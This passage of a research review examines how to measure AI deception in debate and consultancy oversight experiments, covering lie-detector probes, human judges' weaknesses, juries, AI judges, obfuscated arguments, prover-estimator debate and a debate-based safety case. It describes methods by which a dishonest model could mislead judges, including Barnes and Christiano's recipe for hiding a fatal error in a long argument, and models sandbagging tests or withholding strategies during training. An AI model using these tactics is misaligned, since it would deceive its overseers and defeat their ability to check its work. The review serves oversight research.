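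The detectors' error rates also depended on their training data. A detector set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses when its training examples came from the same dataset as those responses. It flagged 3.7% when trained on examples from MASK and 14% when trained on simple true and false statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues report in their summary of the study that the MASK detector flagged at least 43% of honest responses from Qwen models. In a debate experiment, a detector with that error rate would count at least 43 of every 100 honest misreadings as lies. An AI monitor could also have found the lies in this study without a probe, because they were visible in the conversation.

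One of the tests that participants at the FAR.AI workshop rated most highly was to give a debate judge the detector's output and see whether the judge's decisions improve. This would measure whether a detector is useful without first determining what every debater believed.

### Arguing for what the model believes

Belief may also affect how well a model argues. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

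All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the side they believed, and consultants also won more often on that side. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the model's belief, it rated those that went against the belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments.

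The judge's opinions may be a simpler explanation. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, the side the debaters believed would win even if they argued it no better. Carro and colleagues also call their belief measure relatively weak, and no people judged the debates.

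If debaters argue better for what they believe, experiments that assign sides are harder to interpret. A capable debater usually believes the correct answer, so the true side has both the better evidence and a debater who believes it. Part of the true side's advantage would then come from the debater's belief. Training models to argue equally well for anything could remove that part, and false claims would win more often without having become easier to defend.

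To test whether believing a false answer helps a debater defend it, experimenters could find questions on which models disagree. Two models of similar skill, only one of which believes the false answer, could each defend it before the same judges. If the model that believes it succeeded more often over many questions, that would suggest that belief helps.

Letting models choose their side does not reveal their beliefs. When Carro and colleagues described to the models a judge whose opinions opposed theirs, all four often chose the judge's side. Without that description, they rarely chose a side that contradicted their own opinions.

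### A rule for sorting cases

Experimenters can combine the checks as follows for a false-side consultancy or debate. The thresholds are suggestions, and experimenters should set them before seeing any results.

1. Give the model the story and question in ten separate conversations that don't mention a debate. Vary the wording and swap the order of the answers. If it chooses the true answer at least nine times, it knew. If it chooses the false answer at least nine times, it was mistaken. Anything else is unclear. A model guessing at random would pass as knowing about 1% of the time.
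2. Confirm from the transcript that the model argued for the false answer and did not concede. Set aside the session if it conceded.
3. Compare the judge's probabilities before and after. The judge was misled if they chose the false answer and their probability for it rose by at least 20 percentage points.

| Belief check | Judge misled | Judge not misled |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the true answer | Successful deception | Failed deception |
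| Believed the false answer | Error | Error |
| Unclear | Unclassified | Unclassified |

Suppose a consultant has to argue that Russell's greatest fear is losing his mind, but in the belief check it answers "Being lost and alone" ten times out of ten. The deception succeeds if the judge's confidence in "Losing his mind" rises from 50% to 80%, and fails if it drops to 30%. If the consultant had chosen "Losing his mind" nine times in the belief check, the case would be an error regardless of the judge's decision.

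The rule tests the model's belief about the answer, not about each sentence, so it also covers a debater that misleads with true quotations. If the model's scratchpad contradicts the belief check, the case should be marked unclassified. Probes could help researchers choose which transcripts to reread, but current probes are too unreliable to outweigh the other evidence.

Here is how the rule might sort 200 invented consultancies, with no concessions:

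| Belief check | Sessions | False answer accepted | Judge misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the true answer | 150 | 54 | 48 |
| Believed the false answer | 20 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 71 |

The false-acceptance rate is 40%, but only 48 sessions count as successful deception, or 32% of those in which the model knew the truth. Another 102 sessions count as failed deception, 20 count as errors, and 30 are unclassified. If the model knew the truth in all 30 unclassified sessions, the number of successful deceptions would rise from 48 to 58.

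A forecast should use the 32% rate, not the count of 48. If the next model were better at reading and passed the belief check in 190 sessions, the same rate would produce about 61 successful deceptions with no gain in its ability to deceive. The additional questions may also be harder for judges, which could raise the rate. Comparisons between model generations should therefore include only questions on which every model passed the belief check.

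## Human judgment as the measuring instrument

Judges don't know when a debater has completely fooled them. If experimenters ask afterwards whether a debater misled them, most of the judges who say yes will be those who doubted the debater, and many of those will not have been persuaded. For example, if 100 judges each hear a model defend a false answer, 40 might accept it and 45 of the others might report that the model seemed to be misleading them. A model that is better at deceiving might persuade 60 judges, with only 25 reporting any suspicion. Reports of suspicion would then fall by almost half even though the model had deceived 50% more judges.

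Debate experiments avoid this problem by comparing verdicts with an answer key. But a human judge's verdict still depends on what the judge expects, how much time they have and how the arguments are written, so a change in any of these can be mistaken for a change in the model.

### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 41 people judged 16 statements by strangers, each lasting under a minute. Usually half the statements were lies. Without training or equipment, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Their average sensitivity (*d′*) was 0.24, compared with about 1.3 for the people Claude tried to persuade in Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz.

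At these error rates, reported suspicion is almost useless for estimating how much lying there is. If a tenth of all statements were lies, the judges would call about 40% of statements lies, most of them wrongly. If half were lies, a fivefold increase, that figure would rise by less than four percentage points, to about 43%.

In experiments where people caught more lies, they also tended to wrongly doubt more truths. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the experiments differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were (the criterion, in signal detection terms) and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths (sensitivity).

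In *Truth Default Theory*, the psychologist Timothy Levine argues that people believe readily because they assume others are honest until something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, they don't even consider the possibility of a lie. He considers this sensible, because most people are honest most of the time. The tendency is also hard to overcome, as in his first experiment on the subject, even judges he had made highly suspicious leaned towards belief.

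If Levine is right, asking a judge "Did this debater mislead you?" itself triggers suspicion. The answer can't show whether the judge would have become suspicious without being asked, which is what matters for someone using an AI system at home.

### Whether this applies to text written by AI

Most of this research is about people talking, but some used written transcripts. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between judges who read a transcript and judges who heard the speaker, with or without video. Judges who saw only silent video did worse. Judges therefore don't seem to lose much accuracy when they can't see or hear the speaker but can read a transcript.

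Other findings suggest a model's lies could be harder to spot than a person's. Prepared lies were harder to detect than unprepared ones, and a model can prepare thoroughly. Khan and colleagues' debaters, for example, chose the best of 16 drafts. Bond and DePaulo also argue that people imagine liars as anxious and ashamed and look for signs of both, which a model's text need not show.

However, the 54% figure is a poor predictor of how accurately people will judge a debate. Most judges in those experiments had only a stranger's statement and nothing to check it against. The judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates had verified quotations, an opponent's replies and a chance to ask questions, and they were right 84% of the time.

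Politeness may also affect whether judges believe a speaker. Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* describes research by Nils Köbis and colleagues, who found that people hesitate to accuse others of lying because a false accusation has social consequences. Disbelieving a chatbot doesn't insult anyone, so some of the usual bias towards belief could disappear. None of these studies tested this, and greater trust in machines could have the opposite effect.

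Knowing why someone might lie helps people detect lies far more than watching how that person behaves. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who were told about an incentive that predicted lying achieved almost perfect accuracy. In a debate, both debaters want to win, so knowing their incentives doesn't tell the judge which of them has the false side.

According to the National Communication Association, a realistic study of lie detection requires that the researchers know the truth for certain and that the people who lie choose for themselves to do so. Debate experiments with a sound answer key meet the first condition, but most fail the second because the experimenters assign the sides. A model that chose when to lie could lie only when it expected to get away with it.

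### Writing style and verdicts

Liu and colleagues (not the team that ran the quiz) found that the way a debater wrote changed which suspect people blamed in a detective story. They took debates about four stories and rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment: anchoring on early information, a preference for length, a tendency to overlook fallacies, and respect for jargon. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate, either original or rewritten.

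The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker about 67% of the time when that speaker's arguments were rewritten, and about 50% of the time when the opponent's were. The shift is half the difference between these two rates.

The effects of the individual techniques are much less certain:

| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
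|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four effects is statistically significant. All four are in the same direction, and the experiment found no evidence that they differ in strength, but it can't show that any particular technique works.

The 8.6-point figure may be too high for ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues tested each rewritten debate on six AI models, kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed away from it, and regenerated the rest. The human judges therefore saw only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model. The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or object to the jargon.

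However, nobody had optimised the arguments to persuade human judges. A model trained for a long time on human verdicts might find stronger arguments.

Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a manipulation technique, and 11% could name the technique. The 88 people who identified the right side chose that side's suspect 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it after the verdict, so some people may have decided against a side first and then been more willing to call it biased. Either way, people who reported manipulation were less likely to have gone along with it, so counting their reports would have missed many of the verdicts it influenced.

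Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story used only one order, with the culprit's accuser going first in two stories and second in the other two, so the 22-point gap could mean that the second pair of mysteries was harder. The 8.6-point result also comes from only four stories, so it may not hold for other kinds of question.

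Newer models may write differently, which could distort comparisons of deception across model generations. If both debaters adopt a more persuasive style, the effects may largely cancel. In consultancy they would not, because only one model argues, so the false-acceptance rate could rise even if the model had found no better evidence for its falsehoods.

### Confidence after checking

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether giving judges time to check a model's claims is an effective safeguard. The judges were 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer three times: at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer, and after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4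 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but many took finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. One participant who had not understood the legal material wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

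Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. A judge who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 75%. People with the research questions moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers just as much as the others did, and moved less towards its right ones. Experts reviewed the research questions for the problems GPT-4 got wrong, and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

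People can also score well without checking the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter (an average of 4.5 messages from the person, against 5.6), and people did best when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The pattern doesn't prove this, because easy questions may also have needed less discussion. It did not appear on the QuALITY stories, where participants had little prior knowledge.

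A small calculation shows how well this strategy can do. Say a person knows the answer to 40% of two-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives 70%. The model is also right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, they score

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82

The joint score is higher than either the person's or the model's alone, but on the questions the person can't answer, they accept all of the model's errors. If the model improves to 95%, the joint score rises to 97%, but the person still catches none of the model's errors on those questions.

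Researchers can detect judges who simply defer to the model by using assigned consultancy, but can miss them in experiments where the model chooses its own answer. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new procedure with simple deference. When they wrote, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

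### How the set-up changes the measured rate

Judges in a consultancy experiment usually know that about half of the answers they hear will be false, which few people expect of a chatbot. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson (2014) told people that 20%, 50% or 80% of a group of speakers would be truthful, and this affected their early judgments of each statement. Judges are probably more on guard when half the answers are false than they would be in ordinary use, so these experiments probably underestimate how often a rare falsehood would be believed.

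The share of lies also changes overall accuracy, even if judges behave the same way, because people judge truths more accurately than lies. Researchers call this the veracity effect. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this effect in mind and considers the consequences of the usual even split between truths and lies. With Bond and DePaulo's figures for truths and lies, accuracy would be 60% if a tenth of statements were lies, 54% if half were, and 49% if nine-tenths were. The share of lies doesn't directly affect the false-acceptance rate, though that rate can still change if judges become more or less suspicious.

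Experiments need many more sessions when false answers are rare. Detecting a rise in false acceptance from 40% to 55% takes 173 false-side judgments per model, which requires 346 sessions if half the answers are false and 1,730 if only a tenth are. Experimenters could use fewer sessions by running most with half the answers false and a smaller set with a tenth false, and assigning judges to the two conditions at random. Comparing the conditions would let them estimate how much the artificially high share of false answers protects judges from being deceived.

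Warnings raise the same issue. Every debate includes one, since the judge knows that one side's claim is false. Levine's experiment suggests that a warning won't stop people from believing too readily, but a newer model could still look less deceptive if the experimenter words the warning more strongly for that model.

There is little evidence on whether paying judges more makes their verdicts more accurate. Only 12% of the groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's review had any special incentive to be right. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, and Recchia and colleagues offered more than in their earlier pilot, but neither team compared different rates. Higher pay might make judges read more carefully, but it wouldn't help them find a passage that a consultant had left out.

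Time limits could matter more, because checking takes time. Participants in Recchia's experiment had only about 20 minutes for each problem, and many of the research questions would have taken much longer to answer properly. Rushing is also a problem, so Liu and colleagues set a minimum time for each speech and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. Neither experiment varied the time limit, so we don't yet know how much an extra ten minutes would reduce false acceptance.

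Judges get slightly better with practice. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges who had already seen or heard a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. Participants in Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz also became harder for Claude to mislead as the quiz went on. Liu and colleagues' detective-story participants did a practice round with immediate feedback, so they may have been slightly better prepared than members of the public.

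Fatigue could have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the 48 questions took each person about 16 hours of research, spread over several weeks. The researchers put the questions in random order, which keeps tiredness from affecting one kind of question more than another but does not show how much tiredness changed the results.

Professional experience with liars doesn't seem to help. Police do no better than students, according to the National Communication Association. The best individual in the studies Bond and DePaulo examined scored about 75%, but Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that lucky guessing could have produced a score that high. Experimenters therefore can't solve the problem by recruiting gifted lie detectors. Knowledge of the subject can help because an expert can check the content, but an expert who already knows the answer isn't the kind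 of person debate is meant to help.

Recruitment alone can change a result. Recchia's participants took part in two waves. The research questions made participants significantly less accurate in the first wave but had no significant effect on accuracy in the second.

Experimenters can check whether their judges have changed over time by including old transcripts in every new experiment. They could keep 100 transcripts in which an old model defends a false answer, and show some of them to each new group of judges. If the judges' acceptance of these false answers rises from 40% to 48% over two years, the judges have become easier to persuade, and the experimenters should not attribute those eight points to the new models. Old transcripts may start to look dated, so this method can check a comparison between models but can't replace testing them side by side.

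### Juries

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes results, beginning with Condorcet's in the eighteenth century, that show when a majority beats an individual. In the simplest case, each juror is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and they err independently. Three jurors then reach the right verdict with probability

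3*p*² − 2*p*³

which is 0.65 when *p* is 0.6. With 11 jurors it is 0.75, and it approaches 1 as the jury grows.

The probability *p* that a juror is right can be below one half on questions where a debater has found an effective lie. If 60% of people accept the lie, a jury of 11 deciding by majority vote accepts it 75% of the time, and a larger jury accepts it even more often.

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) calls for solutions to the exploitation of judges in debates that break a dispute into smaller disputes. Liu and colleagues cite it for the benefits and vulnerabilities of deciding by jury. A jury can average out one person's mistake, but training rewards debaters for whatever works on most judges, including exploiting mistakes that many jurors share.

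*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for debate rules that still work when one debater can exploit a human judge's errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction *ε* of questions, without anyone knowing which. Experiments can test whether people meet such an assumption. A jury lowers *ε* only where its members are wrong on different questions.

Jurors who read the same transcript all miss whatever it leaves out, so if a consultant has hidden the crucial passage, none of the 11 sees it. Letting each juror question the consultant separately would help somewhat, since one of them might ask for the right passage, but that juror would have to tell the others before the vote.

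Even agreement among judges can mislead. *When consensus acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict freed the accused. Standard theory assumes that judges receive independent evidence, so more votes to convict mean stronger proof of guilt, but this reasoning fails if someone may have captured the court. In a debate, a unanimous verdict could mean that the evidence was clear or that one trick fooled every judge.

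There is only modest evidence that juries judge better than individuals. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of three were right only slightly more often than individuals. *SLMJury* (2026) tested AI juries, using all ten panels of three that could be formed from its five best small AI judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only slightly above the best single judge's 89.55%, because the models shared most of their errors.

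Juries are also awkward measuring instruments because they exaggerate small changes near 50%. If the share of people who accept a false answer rises from 45% to 55%, the share of 11-person juries that accept it rises from 37% to 63%, so a steady improvement in lying would look like a sudden jump. Experimenters can use juries to decide what to believe, but they should forecast and report individual votes.

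### AI models in place of human judges

Using AI judges would remove several of the problems above. A model with fixed weights doesn't get tired, learn from practice or become more trusting over the years. Experimenters could show it the same 5,000 arguments next year for very little money, and no person would have to hear a falsehood.

An AI judge can stand in for human judges only if it makes the same mistakes they do. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in every procedure that Khan and colleagues tested in 2024. Today's best models are far more capable, and on many questions they would be more accurate than people. That makes them better supervisors but, if anything, less suitable as substitutes for human judges, because they will detect falsehoods that still deceive the public.

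Models also differ from people in how readily they believe. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people judged 59% to 64% of messages to be true, while AI models judged 67% to 99% to be true, depending on the prompt. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports on later studies in which AI personas were often better at recognising lies than truths, and much less accurate than people overall. These results come from older models, but they show that changing the prompt or setting can reverse the bias of a model standing in for human judges, while people usually lean towards belief.

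Liu and colleagues' screening partly tests whether models can predict what will sway people. Every rewritten debate shown to people had first swayed at least one AI judge, and together these debates swayed people by 8.6 points. But Liu and colleagues never showed people the debates that failed the screening. Those might have swayed people just as much, in which case the AI judges' reactions would not have predicted people's.

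A reasonable compromise is to let a model judge everything and have people judge a random sample, then use the sample to correct the model:

estimated *F* = *M* + (*h* − *m*)

Here *M* is the share of all false arguments that the AI judge accepts, while *h* and *m* are the shares of the sample that people and the AI judge accept. For example, if the AI judge accepts 36% of 5,000 false arguments, and people accept 42% of a 300-argument sample while the AI judge accepts 37% of it, the estimate is 41%.

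The correction is worth making only if the AI judge agrees closely with people on individual cases. In the example, if they agree on 90% of arguments, experimenters need only about 40% as many human judgments as they would without the correction. If they agree on only two-thirds, as Rahman and colleagues' AI judges did with the participants whose beliefs they were given, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human sample alone.

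They also need a fresh human sample for every new debater. A correction that works for one debater's arguments will work for the next only if people and the AI judge keep disagreeing in the same way, and the new debater may have learned to persuade one of them better than the other.

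## Predicting deception where no answer key exists

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions whose answers nobody can check. But experimenters can count deceptions only on questions whose answers they know, so they would have to use those questions to test all three forecasts about the growth of deception. The forecasts matter most when nobody can check the answer, for example when an AI system argues that its own research results are sound.

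Suppose a model deceives judges on 20% of test questions. Anyone who predicts that it could deceive them about as often on questions nobody can check relies on four premises:

1. The 20% is accurate, so the answer key is right and the test judges resemble the people who will judge later.
2. False answers are no easier to defend on the unchecked questions.
3. An honest opponent can still find the flaws in a false argument.
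4. The model tried as hard to deceive in the test as it would elsewhere.

### Whether the questions are alike

Experimenters can check the accuracy of the measured rate fairly well. Michael and colleagues' debaters reported that about 3% of answers were faulty. That many errors would hardly matter if the deception rate were 20%, but they would make a rate of 1% hard to measure.

It is harder to show that false answers are no easier to defend on questions without an answer key than on questions with one. When a question has an answer key, someone has already found the evidence that settles it, and an honest debater can often show that evidence to the judge. An open question may have no such evidence. The rate also has to hold for later models, but Elasky and colleagues note that every oversight method Engels and colleagues tested succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

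In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post about a new set of debate rules, Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that experience with current models gives good reason to expect their skills to carry over from checkable questions to looser ones. But even if they do, judges could make completely different mistakes on the looser questions.

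Pfau also suggested questions that have definite answers but resemble ones that don't. For example, the debaters, but not the judge, might see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. The liar can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use.

Experimenters can test extrapolation by setting aside the hardest questions with known answers and predicting the results from easier ones. Suppose judges accept 10% of false answers on questions that take an expert an hour and 15% on those that take a day. A forecaster might predict 20% for questions that take a week. If the measured rate were 40%, the forecast would have failed even where answers can be checked. If it were 20%, the forecaster would have some support for extrapolating to slightly harder questions.

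### One hidden error in a hundred steps

Debate relies on an honest opponent finding the flaw in a dishonest argument, which is not always possible. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics problems with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

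In Irving and colleagues' example about counting primes, Bob always knows which of Alice's counts is false. Suppose instead that Alice claims a huge number is prime because it has no factors below some point and none above it. Quick tests can show Bob that the number is not prime, but to say which half of her claim is false, he might have to find a factor, which can be infeasible.

The same thing can happen in an argument with 100 steps, divided into ten parts of ten. Every step has to hold for the conclusion to follow, and one step is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the error is. If the honest debater has to attack one part and then one step within it, the chance of picking the false step is 1 in 100.

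The judge could check steps at random instead. Suppose the judge begins by thinking it equally likely that the argument is sound or contains one error, and every step checked turns out to be true:

| Steps checked | Chance of missing the error if there is one | Judge's probability that there is an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 90 | 10% | 9% |

Ten checks barely change the judge's mind, and a judge who could check 90 steps would hardly need a debate.

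Judges can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments can be just as long. A dishonest opponent can also answer a sound argument by insisting that it must contain an error somewhere. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the debaters' largest disagreement over any final step was roughly 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

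Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building such arguments. The liar picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The liar then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has assumed so many useful falsehoods that the answer is easy to support.

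The liar thinks each step is probably true, so only a belief check on the final answer would expose this kind of deception.

Nobody has measured how often obfuscation works. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes acknowledged that the recipe might fail for many claims, and that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. A low win rate for the false side in debates about short stories is therefore weak evidence that the false side would also lose on questions that need long arguments.

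### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses one subclaim to break down further and bets on whether its estimate is too high or too low. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and the prover gains or loses depending on how far off the estimate was. In earlier rounds, the prover can also gain by pointing out that the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its previous estimate.

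In the 100-step example, the estimator can give each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being sound, then give each step in the chosen part a 99% chance. The prover doesn't know where the error is either, so the step it ends up with is true 99 times in 100. If it bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when the step is false. Its average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

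Hiding the error has earned the prover nothing, and the estimator only had to be honest about its uncertainty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without needing vastly more computation. The proof doesn't guarantee that training would find that estimator, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. The result also holds only on average, so a dishonest prover could still win on particular questions.

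A different problem arises when the prover is honest. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but a dishonest estimator claims the conclusion is false. It can give the same probabilities as before and be off by only 0.01 on any single step. The prover's average gain from the final check is then 0.01 instead of zero, which is a very small reward for telling the truth.

The rules therefore need arguments that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument's breakdown *ρ*-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. (They corrected an error in their original definition in July 2026.) Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning that conclusion would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so *ρ* is 4. In the 100-step argument, one error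 is enough, so *ρ* is 100.

An unstable argument prevents an honest prover from reliably winning but doesn't help a dishonest one, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Barnes objected that this leaves unsolved the original problem of how to accept honest arguments, since anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide an error. Mathematical proofs are unstable because every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

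In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found simpler rules for the same class of arguments. The challenger can win at once by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion. For example, suppose a debater falsely claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion. If the debater says 66 do, at least 17 of those must be misdescribed, so a random pick finds a misdescribed paper at least a quarter of the time. If the debater says only 50 do, there may be just one misdescribed paper to find.

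With *ρ* at 4 and three rounds, the challenger catches a false claim in at least one of every 64 debates on average. About 190 repetitions would give it a 95% chance of catching the claim at least once. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average across questions, and the challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. But Li and colleagues also prove that no debate rules can do much better if they rely only on human verdicts, so better rules alone won't make hidden errors in fragile arguments easy to find.

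Forecasters should record how long the argument for each test question is and how many errors would overturn it. A low false-acceptance rate on questions with plenty of independent evidence supports forecasts about similar questions, but not about questions that depend on long chains of reasoning. Independence can also be hard to establish, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

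The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also assumes the two debaters have similar knowledge. Irving acknowledged in the comments that a much stronger model could make arguments its opponent can't defend against. Pitting a new model on the false side against an old one on the true side breaks this assumption. The comparison is still useful for measuring skill, but experimenters should expect more obfuscation.

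Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play these two roles on QuALITY questions, but the models didn't learn to play well. In one sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with its main claim, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. But they also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and the experiment can't separate these causes. They didn't measure obfuscation, so nobody yet knows whether the new rules prevent it in practice.

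### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate. Its argument would have four parts:

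- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps that share from growing once the agent is at work.
- The agent would need more wrong actions than that to cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so the company wouldn't have to prove what the agent believed, but it would have to show that the people judging the final claims make few systematic errors. They suggest trial debates in areas such as mathematics, where the company can compare verdicts with known answers, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other areas. In those areas, the company could only look for known biases and check that verdicts seem reasonable.

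A false-acceptance rate alone would not be enough for this purpose. If judges accept 10% of false claims, each false claim might fool 10% of judges, so that lying usually loses and training discourages it. Or a tenth of false claims might fool every judge, so that training rewards the agent for finding those claims. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by showing each claim to many judges and reporting how many false claims fool most of them. Because the sketch replaces human judges with an AI model trained to imitate them, the company would also need to show that the model makes the same decisions as they do.

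The sketch also needs much lower error rates than debate experiments have achieved. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run, and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. At an error rate of 0.5%, the company should expect 10 bad actions. At 2%, it should expect 40, which is enough for sabotage, so the argument fails. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, experimenters would need about 600 independent cases with no errors. An answer key that was wrong 3% of the time would make this impossible.

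Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They left the space for evidence of stability blank. They also don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain successful strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a model might withhold its best counterarguments so that people don't learn about them.

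### When a low score is a bad sign

A model could also deliberately argue badly for the false side in a deception test because it expects its developers to retrain it or not release it if it scores high. It might well recognise that it is being tested, as Gemini often did in Smith and colleagues' study.

Jermyn (2022), in *Smoke without fire is scary*, imagines a laboratory that tests models for the abilities they would need to deceive their developers, such as awareness of their own situation and planning beyond the current round of training. Scores rise with model size, then fall for the largest models. Jermyn thinks the laboratory should suspect that the largest models are hiding their abilities, because larger models are rarely worse at anything. More generally, Jermyn finds it worrying when a model has everything it needs to deceive people but shows no sign of doing so.

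Bayes' rule shows how much to worry. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a model is concealing its ability. A concealing model gets a low score with probability 0.9, and any other model does so with probability 0.3. After a low score, the probability of concealment is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be concealing their ability, and 90 of those would score low. Another 270 of the remaining 900 would also score low, so a quarter of the 360 low scorers would be concealing their ability. A low score makes concealment two and a half times as likely, but it still probably has an innocent explanation.

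### Objections to Jermyn's argument

The first comment on Jermyn's post objected that the argument breaks a basic rule of probability, which is that the possible results of a test can't all be evidence for the same conclusion. If finding no deception makes deception more likely, then finding deception must make it less likely, which is absurd.

The example above doesn't break the rule, because it is about concealment. A high score lowers the probability of concealment from 10% to about 1.6%, but the average over both possible results is still 10%. The high score is still bad news because it shows that the model can deceive people.

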